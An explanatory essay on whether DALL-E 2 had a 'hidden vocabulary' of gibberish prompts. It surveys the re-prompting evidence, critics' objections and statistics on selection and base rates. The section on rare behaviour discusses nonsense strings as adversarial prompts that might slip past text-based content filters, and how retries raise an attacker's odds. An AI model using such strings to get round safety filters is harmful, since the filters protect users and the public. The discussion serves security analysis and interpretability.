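# Do image generators have a hidden vocabulary? The evidence, and what outputs can show about a model

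## How a prompt becomes an image, and what "vocabulary" can mean

Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the image generator DALL-E 2 drew garbled words in its pictures, and that these behaved like real words when used as prompts. The prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais", for example, produced pictures of birds. They took this as a sign of a hidden vocabulary, a set of nonwords (strings that are not words in any human language) that the model both produced and responded to.

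DALL-E 2 is a text-to-image model that OpenAI announced in April 2022. A user types a description, called the prompt, and the model returns pictures. Outsiders had only black-box access, meaning they could enter prompts and see the results, but OpenAI did not release the weights (the model's learned numbers). It did publish the design, which Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) describe in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* as a chain of networks. They mention in an appendix that the production version had similar sizes but a modified architecture, longer training and a larger, filtered dataset. The paper therefore describes a close relative of the model that Daras and Dimakis queried, and may not match that model in every detail. One of the paper's test prompts, "A sign that says deep learning", is a convenient example because the images came out wrong.

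### From letters to tokens

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, each a whole word or a word fragment, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. DALL-E 2 uses the kind of list that byte pair encoding (BPE) produces. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE from data compression to machine translation. BPE starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new unit, and repeats. The designer chooses only the number of merges. In the paper's toy example, the text consists of the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". After four merges, the list contains "low" and a word-final "er", so "lower", which is not in the text, is split into "low" + "er".

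BPE can encode almost any string, including nonwords, because it can fall back on single characters. "Apoploe" gets token numbers just as "bird" does, only more of them. A common word becomes a single token, and the token's number doesn't show how the word is spelled. The words in the sign prompt are all common, so each is probably a single token.

### From tokens to an embedding

The tokens go to a text encoder, a network that turns them into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. DALL-E 2 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built the original CLIP from 400 million images and their captions, collected from the internet. DALL-E 2 uses a later version, trained on about 650 million images. The original encoders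 were trained together to match images with captions, a method called contrastive training. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Matching every image with every caption in the batch gives about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are correct. Training adjusts the encoders so that the embeddings in correct pairs become more similar and those in incorrect pairs become less similar. The only information the encoders get about what a word such as "bird" means is which captions came with which images.

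The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To get it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| |b|)

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, −1 opposite directions. The image embeddings in DALL-E 2 have 1,024 entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a photo of a bird has the embedding (4, 3) and a photo of vegetables (3, −4), each of length 5, and that the caption "a bird" has (3, 4), also of length 5. Caption and bird photo then score (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, and caption and vegetable photo (3×3 − 4×4) / 25 = −0.28. With two more invented texts:

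| Text | Embedding | Cosine with bird photo | Cosine with vegetable photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a bird" | (3, 4) | 0.96 | −0.28 |
| "some vegetables" | (5, −12) | −0.25 | 0.97 |
| a nonword | (2, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The nonword in the last row still gets an embedding, which will lie nearer to some pictures than to others. CLIP's training task had no option for "none of these". When CLIP ranks images for a text, it multiplies the cosines by a learned factor, about 14 at the start of training and at most 100, and converts the results into probabilities. This can make a small difference in cosine look like a firm meaning. At a factor of 14, the nonword's cosines of 0.80 for the bird and 0.60 for the vegetables give the bird a probability of roughly 95%. At 100, the probability of the vegetables is close to zero.

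DALL-E 2 does not run that ranking when it draws, and what it draws can differ from the top-ranked label. Ramesh and colleagues used a picture of an apple with the word "iPod" over it. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and the apple 0.02%, but the drawing stage of DALL-E 2, working from the same image's embedding, kept producing apples and never produced an iPod. So even knowing exactly which label lies nearest to a nonword would not tell us what picture DALL-E 2 will produce from it.

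### From the embedding to a picture

A caption's embedding and its picture's embedding end up close but not identical, and one caption fits many pictures. DALL-E 2 therefore has a middle stage, the prior, which takes the caption and its text embedding and predicts an image embedding to go with them. A decoder then draws a picture to fit. With y for the caption, zᵢ for the image embedding and x for the picture, Ramesh and colleagues write the whole system as

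P(x | y) = P(x | zᵢ, y) · P(zᵢ | y)

where P(zᵢ | y) is the prior and P(x | zᵢ, y) the decoder. The prior earns its place. In a comparison with small models, pictures made through a prior scored 7.99 on FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures where lower is better; feeding the text embedding straight into that decoder gave 16.55.

The decoder is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general method. During training, developers add random noise to a captioned picture and have the network predict that noise from the noisy picture, the step number and the caption's embedding. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt's embedding to help estimate the noise in the current picture, and the update produces a slightly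 cleaner one.

For the sign prompt the full course is this:

1. BPE cuts "A sign that says deep learning" into tokens.
2. CLIP's text encoder turns the tokens into a text embedding.
3. The prior (in the better of the two versions, itself a diffusion model) generates two candidate image embeddings, and the system keeps the one that agrees more with the text embedding.
4. The decoder, with 3.5 billion parameters, turns noise into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels in 250 steps.
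5. Two smaller diffusion models enlarge the picture to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side, with no input from the prompt.

The prior and the decoder both involve chance, so a prompt determines a range of possible images rather than a single one. The caption also reaches the decoder by a second route, through the decoder's own text encoder. Daras and Dimakis leave out this route when they describe the conditioning as CLIP's text embeddings. The omission may not matter much, because Ramesh and colleagues kept the route hoping it would capture aspects of language that CLIP misses, but found that it helped little.

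During training, the developers blanked out the CLIP embedding 10% of the time and dropped the caption 50% of the time, so the decoder also learned to generate images without instructions. A prompt that conveyed nothing would presumably still produce a picture of something. The base rate of a kind of image is how often it appears when the prompt has nothing to do with it. Anyone who says that a nonword means "bird" has to show that it produces birds more often than the base rate.

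### Why the lettering came out garbled

The samples for the sign prompt show incoherent lettering. Ramesh and colleagues suggest two causes. CLIP's embedding may not precisely record the spelling of text in a picture. BPE probably makes the problem worse because it hides the caption's spelling from the model. The model has no general way to get from a token to its letters, so to draw a word correctly, it needs to have been trained on images that show each of the word's tokens written out.

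*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) tested the spelling part of this explanation. The researchers trained image generators on the same data for the same number of steps and changed only the text encoder. Some generators used T5, which, like DALL-E 2's CLIP encoder, receives tokens that don't show how words are spelled. Others used ByT5, which reads text byte by byte. Each generator drew four pictures of a sign for each of 500 words, and text-recognition software scored the results. The byte-level encoders raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points on the most frequent words and more than 30 on the rarest. This strongly supports the explanation but doesn't prove it for DALL-E 2, because neither encoder is CLIP and the two differ in other ways (ByT5's training covered over a hundred languages). Generators with ByT5 also still dropped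 or merged letters occasionally, which suggests that some of the errors arise in the drawing stage.

The kind of spelling mistake is more informative for this question. The T5 generators drew "fighted" for "fought", and across 23 irregular verbs they wrongly added a regular ending in 11% of samples. They also turned "demonstrated" into "demonstrafied". At least one in ten common words was misspelled in all four pictures. If an encoder represents "past tense of fight" without the letters of "fought", the generator will tend to draw strings that look related to the right word. Daras and Dimakis observed that DALL-E 2's gibberish "is not as random as it initially appears", but we would expect that from poor spelling alone.

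Most image generators of 2025 and 2026 have a different text encoder. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (Chandrasegaran, Zhao et al., 2026) describes the predominant design as a separate language model, trained beforehand on text, whose embeddings guide the image generator. The paper's own Halcyon models skip that training and learn language only from captions. Qwen-Image's developers chose Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, partly because its language and visual representations were already aligned (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). According to *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), its successor uses Qwen3-VL, accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens and can draw whole slides and posters, though the report still lists distorted and missing characters in very long texts among the field's problems. *Ovis-Image Technical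 Report* (2025) claims that a 7-billion-parameter model matches the lettering of 20-billion-parameter systems, so size is apparently not the decisive factor. If these developers' accounts of their own products are roughly right, current generators draw far less gibberish, and the 2022 method of typing that gibberish back in as a prompt has less to start from.

### Three senses of "vocabulary"

Much of the disagreement over DALL-E 2 comes from different uses of the word "vocabulary". In the plainest use, a model's vocabulary is its list of tokens, which engineers set before training. The original CLIP's list has 49,152 entries, all in lower case. An entry need not mean anything, and "er", for example, does not. The splitting of "Apoploe" into entries on the list shows only that BPE works as Sennrich and colleagues designed it to.

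"Vocabulary" can also mean a stable mapping from strings to pictures. Anyone with black-box access to a generator can observe such a mapping, and any working generator has one for ordinary English words. The hidden vocabulary claim is that a model also has one for nonwords that it generates itself, so that using these nonwords as prompts consistently produces images of particular concepts.

"Vocabulary" can also mean the set of concepts inside the network. A model's activations are the numbers it computes between prompt and picture, and a feature is a direction or pattern in them that corresponds to a concept. Researchers now list features with tools such as sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. The DALL-E 2 paper gives a simple example of a meaningful direction in the embeddings. Ramesh and colleagues took the difference between the text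 embeddings of "a photo of an adult lion" and "a photo of lion cub" and moved the embedding of a lion picture in that direction. The pictures they decoded along the path changed from a lion to a cub. The direction functions like a word here, though it is a list of numbers and not a string. Looking for features requires white-box access, which includes the weights and activations as well as the inputs and outputs.

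Daras and Dimakis wrote of "a hidden vocabulary that the model seems to have developed internally", a phrase that doesn't distinguish the mapping from the features. Their evidence consists of typed prompts and the images the model returned, so it is most directly about the mapping. A model could well have many features without having nonwords that reliably activate them.

### What a hidden vocabulary would need

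A hidden vocabulary in the strong sense would need four properties. Daras and Dimakis looked at versions of all four, in what they call a very preliminary study.

1. *The same string gives the same concept.* Since chance enters every picture, this is a matter of rates: over many pictures, the concept has to turn up well above its base rate.
2. *It does so in different sentences.* "Bird" still gives a bird in "a cartoon of a bird" and in "a bird on a snowy roof". A nonword that works only by itself may owe its effect to the absence of anything else in the prompt.
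3. *Strings combine.* Two nonwords in one prompt should give both concepts, in the relation that the prompt states. This calls for some leniency, because DALL-E 2 stumbled over plain English of the same form: Ramesh and colleagues report that it struggled with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". A failure with nonwords counts for little unless real words in the same sentence succeed.
4. *The text the model draws matches the text it responds to.* If a prompt about vegetables leads the model to draw some nonword, then re-prompting, which means typing the drawn text back in as a new prompt, should give vegetables.

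Only the fourth property would make the vocabulary the model's own, because strings that a person found by searching could have the other three even if the model had never drawn them. The fourth is also the hardest to explain, because DALL-E 2 takes in typed text as tokens and produces drawn lettering as pixels, and no part of the system converts one into the other. For real words, the training data can supply the link. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 random images from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures (not the one used to train DALL-E 2), and found that around 71% contained text and around 60% showed some correspondence between that text and the caption. A generator can learn from enough such pictures that the token "stop" goes with the drawn letters S, T, O, P. Presumably no caption ever contained "Apoploe vesrreaitais", so if drawn and typed nonwords do match, the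 cause must be something other than captions that repeat them.

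## The view that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary

Giannis Daras, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, ran the tests with Alexandros Dimakis, a professor there. The strongest version of their claim is that the garbled text in DALL-E 2's images carries some of the prompt's meaning, and that the model responds to that same meaning when someone enters the text as a prompt.

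### Re-prompting, step by step

The method has four steps:

1. Pick a concept and ask for a picture with writing in it. Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language* lists three sample prompts for vegetables: a book with the word written on it, two people talking about vegetables with subtitles, and the word written in ten languages.
2. Read the letters in the picture by eye and type them out.
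3. Enter the string, or a part of it, as a new prompt with nothing added.
4. Check whether the new pictures have a concept in common, and whether that concept fits the original prompt.

The best-known example began with the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". DALL-E 2 returned a picture with gibberish text, which Daras and Dimakis read as "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When they entered each phrase as a prompt, "Vicootes" produced images of vegetables or vegetable dishes, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds. The researchers suggested, half joking, that the farmers were talking about birds getting at their vegetables.

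"Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, as the claim predicts. The birds are harder to explain, because the prompt did not mention them. A defender could reply that farmers talking about vegetables might also complain about birds. But they might complain about slugs or rain too, and if pictures of those would also have counted as a match, it is hard to think of a picture that would not have. A nonword that reliably produces birds is still evidence that a string can have a stable effect, but it is much weaker evidence that text drawn in an image matches the meaning of the prompt behind that image.

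The second example does better on this point. The prompt "Two whales talking about food, with subtitles" produced a picture containing the text "Wa ch zod rea", and that text, used as a prompt, produced pictures of seafood. The original prompt includes food, and whales eat seafood, so one could argue that the string reflected the setting as well as the topic. But the standard was again loose, because nobody had written down beforehand which pictures would count. Fish, a whale, open sea or a plate of anything edible would have looked like a success.

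Step 2 also involves more judgement than it seems to. According to *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, many of the characters came out distorted and the researchers had to interpret them. Someone else might have read them differently and put a different string back into the model. On Daras's web page, the bird string appears as "Apoploe vesrreaitars" in the farmers example and as "Apoploe vesrreaitais" everywhere else. This may only be a typo. If both spellings produce birds, the effect survives a changed letter, much as a misspelled English word often still works in a prompt.

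### How often the strings worked

The bird string was the most reliable by a distance. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* describes the result as birds and other flying creatures in most attempts, without a figure for how many attempts there were. Better evidence comes from someone who thought that most of the claim was false. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, ran his own prompts and conceded that the string gave birds "every time", as HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* quotes him. A critic who repeats a result and gets it too is worth more than another example from the people who made the claim. (The first word does look a little like Apodidae, the scientific name of the swift family.)

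The other strings produced the expected subject less often. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which the researchers took to mean "bugs or pests", gave insects in about half of the pictures and various other creatures in the rest. In a thread on 3 June 2022, Daras put the rate for three more strings, "tiboer", "doitcdces" and "comafuruder", at about 4 in 10.

These rates are low for a word but could still be far above the base rate. If the base rate for insects were 2%, a string that produced insects half the time would raise it 25-fold. But the other half of the pictures for "Contarra" showed animals too. The string may produce animals in general, with insects as a common kind. In that case, its insect rate should be compared with the share of insects among DALL-E 2's animal pictures, which would be well above 2%.

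The precision of each rate also depends on how many pictures it was calculated from. If "about 4 in 10" means four pictures out of ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so the string could hardly work or could work most of the time. With 40 out of 100, the interval would run from about 30% to 50%.

All the rates are for strings that the researchers picked because they worked. Daras and Dimakis acknowledged this, writing that some of the text gave random images on re-prompting and that finding robust strings took "a lot of experimentation". They did not report how many strings they tried, so nobody can estimate how large the vocabulary would be. Two or three working strings would hardly be a vocabulary. But the small number they found is only weak evidence against a larger one, because two people typing prompts by hand would find only a few words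 even if there were thousands.

### Strings in sentences

Daras and Dimakis first combined a string with English words by asking for images in different styles. The prompt "painting of Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced a painting of a bird, and the string also produced birds in other styles, including cartoons. This is good evidence that the effect did not depend on using the string alone.

In some of the styled pictures, however, the birds became flying insects, and the researchers widened the gloss from "birds" to "something that flies". That is reasonable in principle, since a nonword need not match any single English word, and linguists who work on unknown languages revise glosses all the time. But a linguist would then try the new gloss on new cases. If the string means something that flies, it should sometimes produce bats, kites or aeroplanes, perhaps in a prompt set at an airport. Without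 such a test, the wider gloss only describes the pictures already generated.

"Vicootes" was less consistent. Daras accepted in his posts that it meant vegetables in some contexts but not others, and he described the vocabulary as robust in easy prompts but not in hard ones.

The most striking test put two strings in one sentence: "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". Some of the pictures, though not all, showed birds eating bugs. "Some" is about what the claim predicts. If the first string gives a bird nearly every time, the second gives insects half the time, and the two act independently, then both should appear in about half of the pictures:

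P(bird and insect) ≈ 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

For two strings that each work 4 times in 10, the same calculation gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or about one picture in six, so the failures in this case don't count against the hidden-vocabulary view.

But the successes have a simpler explanation. "Eating" is an English word, and a bird that is eating often has an insect in its beak, so the first string and the verb could have produced the whole scene without the second string. Two controls would help separate these possibilities. One would keep "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating" and replace the "bugs" string with an unrelated nonword. If the insects still appeared, the "bugs" string wasn't responsible for them. The other would swap the two strings, so that the prompt would mean bugs eating birds. That scene would be hard for DALL-E 2 to draw, so the test would also need the plain English prompt "bugs eating birds"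 as a benchmark.

There is some evidence of how well DALL-E 2 handled plain English. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) counted how often the model drew both senses of an ambiguous word in one picture. It drew both in 11 of 12 pictures for "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" and in all 12 for "A fan at a hot sports event". DALL-E 2 tended to include everything the word could evoke, where an English reader would give it one meaning.

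So a picture with a bird and a bug in it shows at most that both strings evoked something, and doesn't show that the model treated one as the eater and the other as the meal. The counts also give a rough scale. In the stadium prompt, the sense of "bat" that the sentence did not call for still turned up in at least 11 pictures of 12, while the "bugs" string managed about half with no competition at all. (The stadium surely helped, so the comparison is somewhat unkind to the nonword.)

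A further weakness is that the evidence for the four properties of a hidden vocabulary comes from different strings. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is the best case for consistency, stability across sentences and combination, but it appeared in an image generated from a prompt about vegetables and produced birds when used as a prompt. "Vicootes" and "Wa ch zod rea" are the best cases for a match between drawn and typed text, but "Vicootes" depended on context and "Wa ch zod rea" has no published rate. No string in the examples clearly had all four properties, and the evidence for the match rests on two loosely scored successes.

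### From "secret language" to "hidden vocabulary"

On 31 May 2022, Daras announced in his first post that DALL-E 2 had a secret language. The post spread widely and drew objections within hours. According to Analytics India Magazine, Rachael Tatman, a language technology educator, called the paper helpful as an illustration of how easily people see things in a "language-y" way. The researchers changed the title to "hidden vocabulary" and thanked Tatman and others for their comments. They also included a limitations section with the half-and-half result for the "bugs" string and the warning that robust strings were hard to find.

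The change from "language" to "vocabulary" makes the claim much smaller. Unlike a vocabulary, a language has rules for combining words, which let someone who knows the words understand a sentence they haven't met before. The researchers' only evidence for such rules was a single kind of sentence with an English verb in the middle, so the smaller claim fits their evidence better.

The abstract is more careful still. In it, DALL-E 2 "seems to have" a hidden vocabulary, the long string "(sometimes)" means bugs or pests, and the prompts are often consistent in isolation but only sometimes in combinations. The Workshop on Score-Based Methods at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, listed that version as a poster on 2 December. But Daras's own page for the paper still uses the broader phrase "the DALLE-2 language" several times.

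*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) concluded that even the narrower term, hidden vocabulary, "may be misleading" and that it was unclear how robustly gibberish was linked to concepts. It still treated the effect as worth investigating.

More recent work has kept the phrases but moved away from the original claim. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) uses "hidden language" to mean the connections a system makes between concepts, a definition that doesn't involve gibberish. Its basic "vocabulary" is 150 common concepts, which form 150 × 149 / 2 = 11,175 pairs to test.

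*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) is closer to the 2022 work. It reports that nonwords such as "snudgeoid" and "broomix" produce coherent visual concepts in an image generator with a CLIP text encoder. This makes it more believable that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" had a stable effect. But people made up these nonwords rather than taking them from the generator's images, so the result is not evidence about whether the garbled text a model draws matches the text it responds to.

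### The argument from rare behaviour

Daras and Dimakis also argued that a system that behaves in wildly unpredictable ways is a problem for security and for interpretability (the effort to understand how a model arrives at its outputs), even if it does so rarely and only with strange prompts. This argument doesn't depend on how large or consistent the vocabulary is. In the June thread, Daras called the strings an adversarial attack, meaning an input that someone chooses to make a model misbehave, and pointed out that an attack need not work every time. HotHardware quotes him as saying that one time in ten would be enough to worry about. He and Dimakis had already conjectured in their paper that the strings were adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder.

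The security half of the argument is about filters. Services block prompts that ask for forbidden content, and they do so by examining the text. A nonword that evokes a forbidden concept might get through, because a filter that looks for known words would find none. The attacker can also try again. With a success rate of p per picture, the chance of at least one success in n pictures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

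If a prompt works one time in ten, an attacker who generates ten pictures has a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 pictures raise that to 90%. At the 4-in-10 rate of "tiboer", five pictures give a 92% chance. A success rate far too low for a word in a language is therefore enough for an attack, and the researchers are right on this point.

The argument about filters holds even if the model has no hidden vocabulary. It requires only that some string evokes a particular concept above that concept's base rate, and that the filter misses the string. It doesn't matter whether the model drew the string first, whether the string combines with others, or how many such strings there are.

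The published strings don't show that gibberish prompts can bypass content filters, because they produced birds, bugs, vegetables and seafood, which no filter would stop. Daras and Dimakis wrote that gibberish prompts "may be used" to bypass filters, which is a prediction about other strings. Their method is also poorly suited to finding those strings, because it starts by asking for a picture with the concept's name written in it. Someone looking for a nonword for a forbidden concept would first have to submit the forbidden word, and the filter would presumably block that prompt. The attacker could hope for an accident, as when a prompt about vegetables led to a string that produced birds, or could make up nonwords without looking at the model's lettering. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* takes the second approach.

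The interpretability half of the argument is harder to assess, partly because "unpredictable" covers two complaints. One is that a person who reads the prompt can't tell what the picture will show. The other is that the same prompt produces different things on different occasions. The first complaint applies to "Apoploe vesrreaitais", and both apply to "Contarra". If DALL-E 2 had a true vocabulary, the first complaint would be answered, because anyone who learned the words could predict the pictures. The interpretability argument therefore gets stronger in one respect as the vocabulary claim gets weaker.

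The argument still needs at least one string with a specific and repeatable effect. DALL-E 2 returned a picture for any prompt, so getting a coherent picture from a nonsense prompt was normal. If a nonword only produced whatever the model drew by default, there would be little to explain, and an attacker couldn't use it to target a particular concept. The bird string is a good candidate because Hilton also got birds from it.

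A hidden vocabulary would give developers a reason to check the generated pictures as well as the prompts, because checking the picture catches a forbidden image whether the prompt was an English sentence, a misspelling or a string like "Vicootes".

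## The view that it was chance, selection and default pictures

Benjamin Hilton, the research analyst who got the same birds as Daras and Dimakis, thought that luck explained most of their other results. He posted his own tests of DALL-E 2 in reply to Daras, and Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* quotes his best guess as "It's random chance." The explanation is stronger if it also includes selection and default pictures. Anyone who tries many strings and keeps the successes will end up with some that seem to have meanings. An image generator produces a picture for every prompt, so it may have stock pictures for prompts that it has learned nothing about.

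Chance, selection and default pictures together explain the results for the weaker strings fairly well. They don't rule out the bird result, but they change what it is evidence for.

### Hilton's checks

Hilton tested the "bugs" string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", by itself and then with a style added. The string was already unreliable by itself, since Daras and Dimakis had found insects in only about half of its pictures. When Hilton added "3D render", he got sea creatures and rocks. He also tried "cartoon" and "painting". Vice summarized the checks as showing that the phrases did not work consistently across variations of the prompt.

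An ordinary noun keeps its meaning when "3D render" is added to the prompt. The phrase describes how a picture should look and leaves the subject open, so a string that meant "bugs" should have given rendered bugs. If the string meant "animals", that might explain the sea creatures but not the rocks. Bad luck could explain the missing insects only if Hilton looked at very few pictures. If each picture still had a 50% chance of showing an insect, a set of four would contain none about 6% of the time, and a set of ten about 0.1% of the time.

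"Vicootes" had a similar problem. Hilton also tried it in other styles, and Daras conceded that it meant vegetables in some contexts but not in others.

Hilton tried the bird string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", in several styles and accepted that it really did give birds, so he can't have meant "random chance" to explain it. His second guess, that the string looks like a scientific name for some bird or bug, fits better. If that guess is right, the effect is real and comes from the spelling.

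For his last check, on the match between drawn and typed text, Hilton entered "Two whales talking about food, with subtitles" again. According to IFLScience's *Text to image AI has created its own secret language researcher claims*, the first few results were no use, and he kept generating until he got text he could read, which was "Evve waeles".

Stopping at the first legible text is a fairly harmless form of selection, because Hilton chose the string before he could know what it would evoke. It may favour strings that look like real words, which are easier to read. "Waeles" looks like a misspelling of "whales", a word in the prompt, so poor spelling is enough to explain it. It also has little in common with "Wa ch zod rea", the text that Daras got from the same prompt. If DALL-E 2 had a word for seafood, we might expect to see it more than once. But English also has many words for food,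 and two samples are weak evidence either way.

The paper itself has more examples of this variability. Daras and Dimakis found the "bugs" string by running the farmers prompt again, so a single prompt gave them strings that they took to mean vegetables, birds and bugs. The paper also prints a longer form of the whale string, "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.", and says the drawn text was that or something close to it. The clearest match would be in the introduction, where gibberish from "An image of the word airplane" frequently produced airplanes when they typed it back in, but they print neither the string nor a count.

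### Easy and hard contexts

Daras replied that the strings work in easy contexts but fail in hard ones. This is fair in principle, because DALL-E 2 also failed on difficult prompts in plain English, and people did not conclude from those failures that it had not learned words such as "cube".

The reply doesn't work for Hilton's examples, because "3D render" isn't a hard context. The "bugs" string failed there, whereas DALL-E 2 would presumably have had no trouble with "a 3D render of a beetle", which is the relevant comparison. The reply also risks circularity. If the only sign that a context is hard is that the string failed in it, no failure could count against the claim. Daras would have needed to say beforehand which prompts were hard, or to measure their difficulty with real words.

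The reply still supports a smaller claim, that the strings have a weak effect which other words can easily override. Later work on a different image generator, Midjourney, makes this plausible. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that Midjourney seemed not to recognise. When unknown terms were put into longer prompts, Midjourney tended to draw the familiar words and leave the unknown ones out. "Contarra" behaved in much the same way when Hilton added other words to the prompt. A weak effect is enough for the security argument, which only requires the strings to work occasionally, but a string that loses its meaning whenever the prompt mentions a style is a poor candidate for a word.

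### Any string lands somewhere

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, accepted the bird result and rejected the explanation for it. Bach (2022) argued in a thread on 31 May, the day of Daras's first post, that the connection between the birds and the model's drawn text was "spurious". His argument has three steps:

1. DALL-E 2 draws text by piecing together letters and parts of letters. It isn't precise enough to spell consistently, so the drawn strings bear some resemblance to what the prompt asked for but come out different every time.
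2. Apart from that resemblance, the strings are random. But the model computes a visual equivalent for any string whatever, because every string has some position in the embedding space.
3. A random string can therefore point to a consistent region of that space, and the model will often draw the same kind of thing for it.

Bach describes image generation as a process that starts from noise and moves towards a picture with the highest measured similarity to the text. DALL-E 2 doesn't quite work that way, since its decoder removes noise under the guidance of an embedding and doesn't maximise a similarity score, but the argument still holds. The text encoder involves no chance, so "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gets the same text embedding every time, and only the later stages vary. We should therefore expect some regularity in the pictures from any string, even one typed at random.

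It follows that consistency alone is weak evidence of meaning. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only as far as it is more probable under the first. In odds form,

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | vocabulary) / P(evidence | no vocabulary)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a string from a hidden vocabulary has a 90% chance of giving consistent pictures and a random string has a 60% chance. Finding a consistent string then multiplies the odds that a vocabulary exists by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A match between the pictures and the prompt that led the model to draw the string is stronger evidence. If a vocabulary string had a 90% chance of such a match and a random string 10%, each match would multiply the odds by 9. The bird string gave the most consistent pictures, but they don't clearly match its original prompt, which was about vegetables.

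Bach may have overstated his case. Some drawn strings gave random images when Daras and Dimakis typed them back in, so not every string gives consistent images, and nobody has published what share of random strings do. Bach also says the drawn strings are "somewhat similar" to what the prompt asked for. If so, the link between drawn and typed text isn't entirely spurious. A string that looks like "whales" might produce images of whales because of the resemblance.

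### How many hits luck would produce

Some of this can be worked out. Take a concept with a base rate of 10%, and suppose that a nonword has no effect on the picture at all. The number of hits in ten pictures then follows the binomial distribution,

P(k hits in 10) = C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k pictures out of ten. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 hits are 0.349, 0.387, 0.194 and 0.057. That leaves 0.013 for four or more. Someone who tested a single string for a single concept, with both fixed in advance, would have decent evidence that the string did something.

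Daras and Dimakis tried more than one string, though they never reported how many. If it was 50, the probability that at least one useless string reaches four hits is

1 − (1 − 0.0128)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47

So a string that works 4 times in 10 could easily be the best of a useless batch. The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate of the concept | 4 or more hits in 10, one string | At least one such string among 50 |
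|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00003 | 0.0015 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.013 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.998 |

The case for luck depends on the base rate, which is how often insects appear for nonwords in general. If it is 2%, luck is a bad explanation even after 50 tries, but if it is 20%, luck is almost guaranteed to produce a "word". Neither side of the dispute had a measured base rate for DALL-E 2, so both were guessing about the number that matters most. The rate for nonwords could be much higher than the share of all pictures that show insects, which a defender of the vocabulary would point out is small.

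The researchers also chose the concept after they had seen the pictures. If the pictures had shown boats instead of birds, they could have concluded that the string meant boats. Suppose that any of ten subjects would have counted, and that each appears in 10% of pictures by chance. A meaningless string then has about a 0.13 probability of showing at least one of those subjects in four or more of ten pictures. Among 50 meaningless strings, about six would do so. Under these assumptions, luck and selection would be more than enough to produce all three of Daras's 4-in-10 strings.

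Generous scoring would raise the numbers further, and there is some evidence that people score generously. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people a picture with a prompt that asked for a woman in a white dress with a black raven on her head, but they had generated it with the nonword "greagoft" in place of "raven". The participants rated their satisfaction at 4.9 out of 7 on average, slightly above the 4.6 they gave to another picture that did come from its stated prompt. The researchers explain that the raven picture looked almost as if a raven could be there. When they replaced "leaves and flowers" in another prompt, the change was easier to notice and the average rating was only 2.6. These are single pictures, and rating satisfaction isn't the same as judging a match, but the raven result suggests that a label can lead people to accept a picture that only comes close.

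None of this touches a string that gives birds ten times in ten. At a base rate of 10%, the probability is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Allowing for 50 strings and ten possible subjects still leaves it at about one in 20 million. Even if birds appeared in 30% of pictures for no reason, the probability of a perfect ten among 50 strings would be only about 0.0003. Hilton's repetition is stronger still, because he took the string and its gloss from Daras and Dimakis. He had nothing to select. (Neither side published a count, so "every time" may have been more or fewer than ten.)

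But the calculation treats the pictures as independent, and Bach's argument implies that they aren't. If a string's embedding determines what kind of thing the model draws, chance operates only once, when the string gets its embedding, and all ten pictures then show the same kind of thing. Suppose that one nonword in ten happens to get an embedding that produces birds. Then the probability that a given nonword produces birds ten times in ten is close to 0.1, and someone who tries 50 nonwords will almost certainly find at least one that does (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995). If the rate is one nonword in a hundred, the probability of finding one is still about 0.39.

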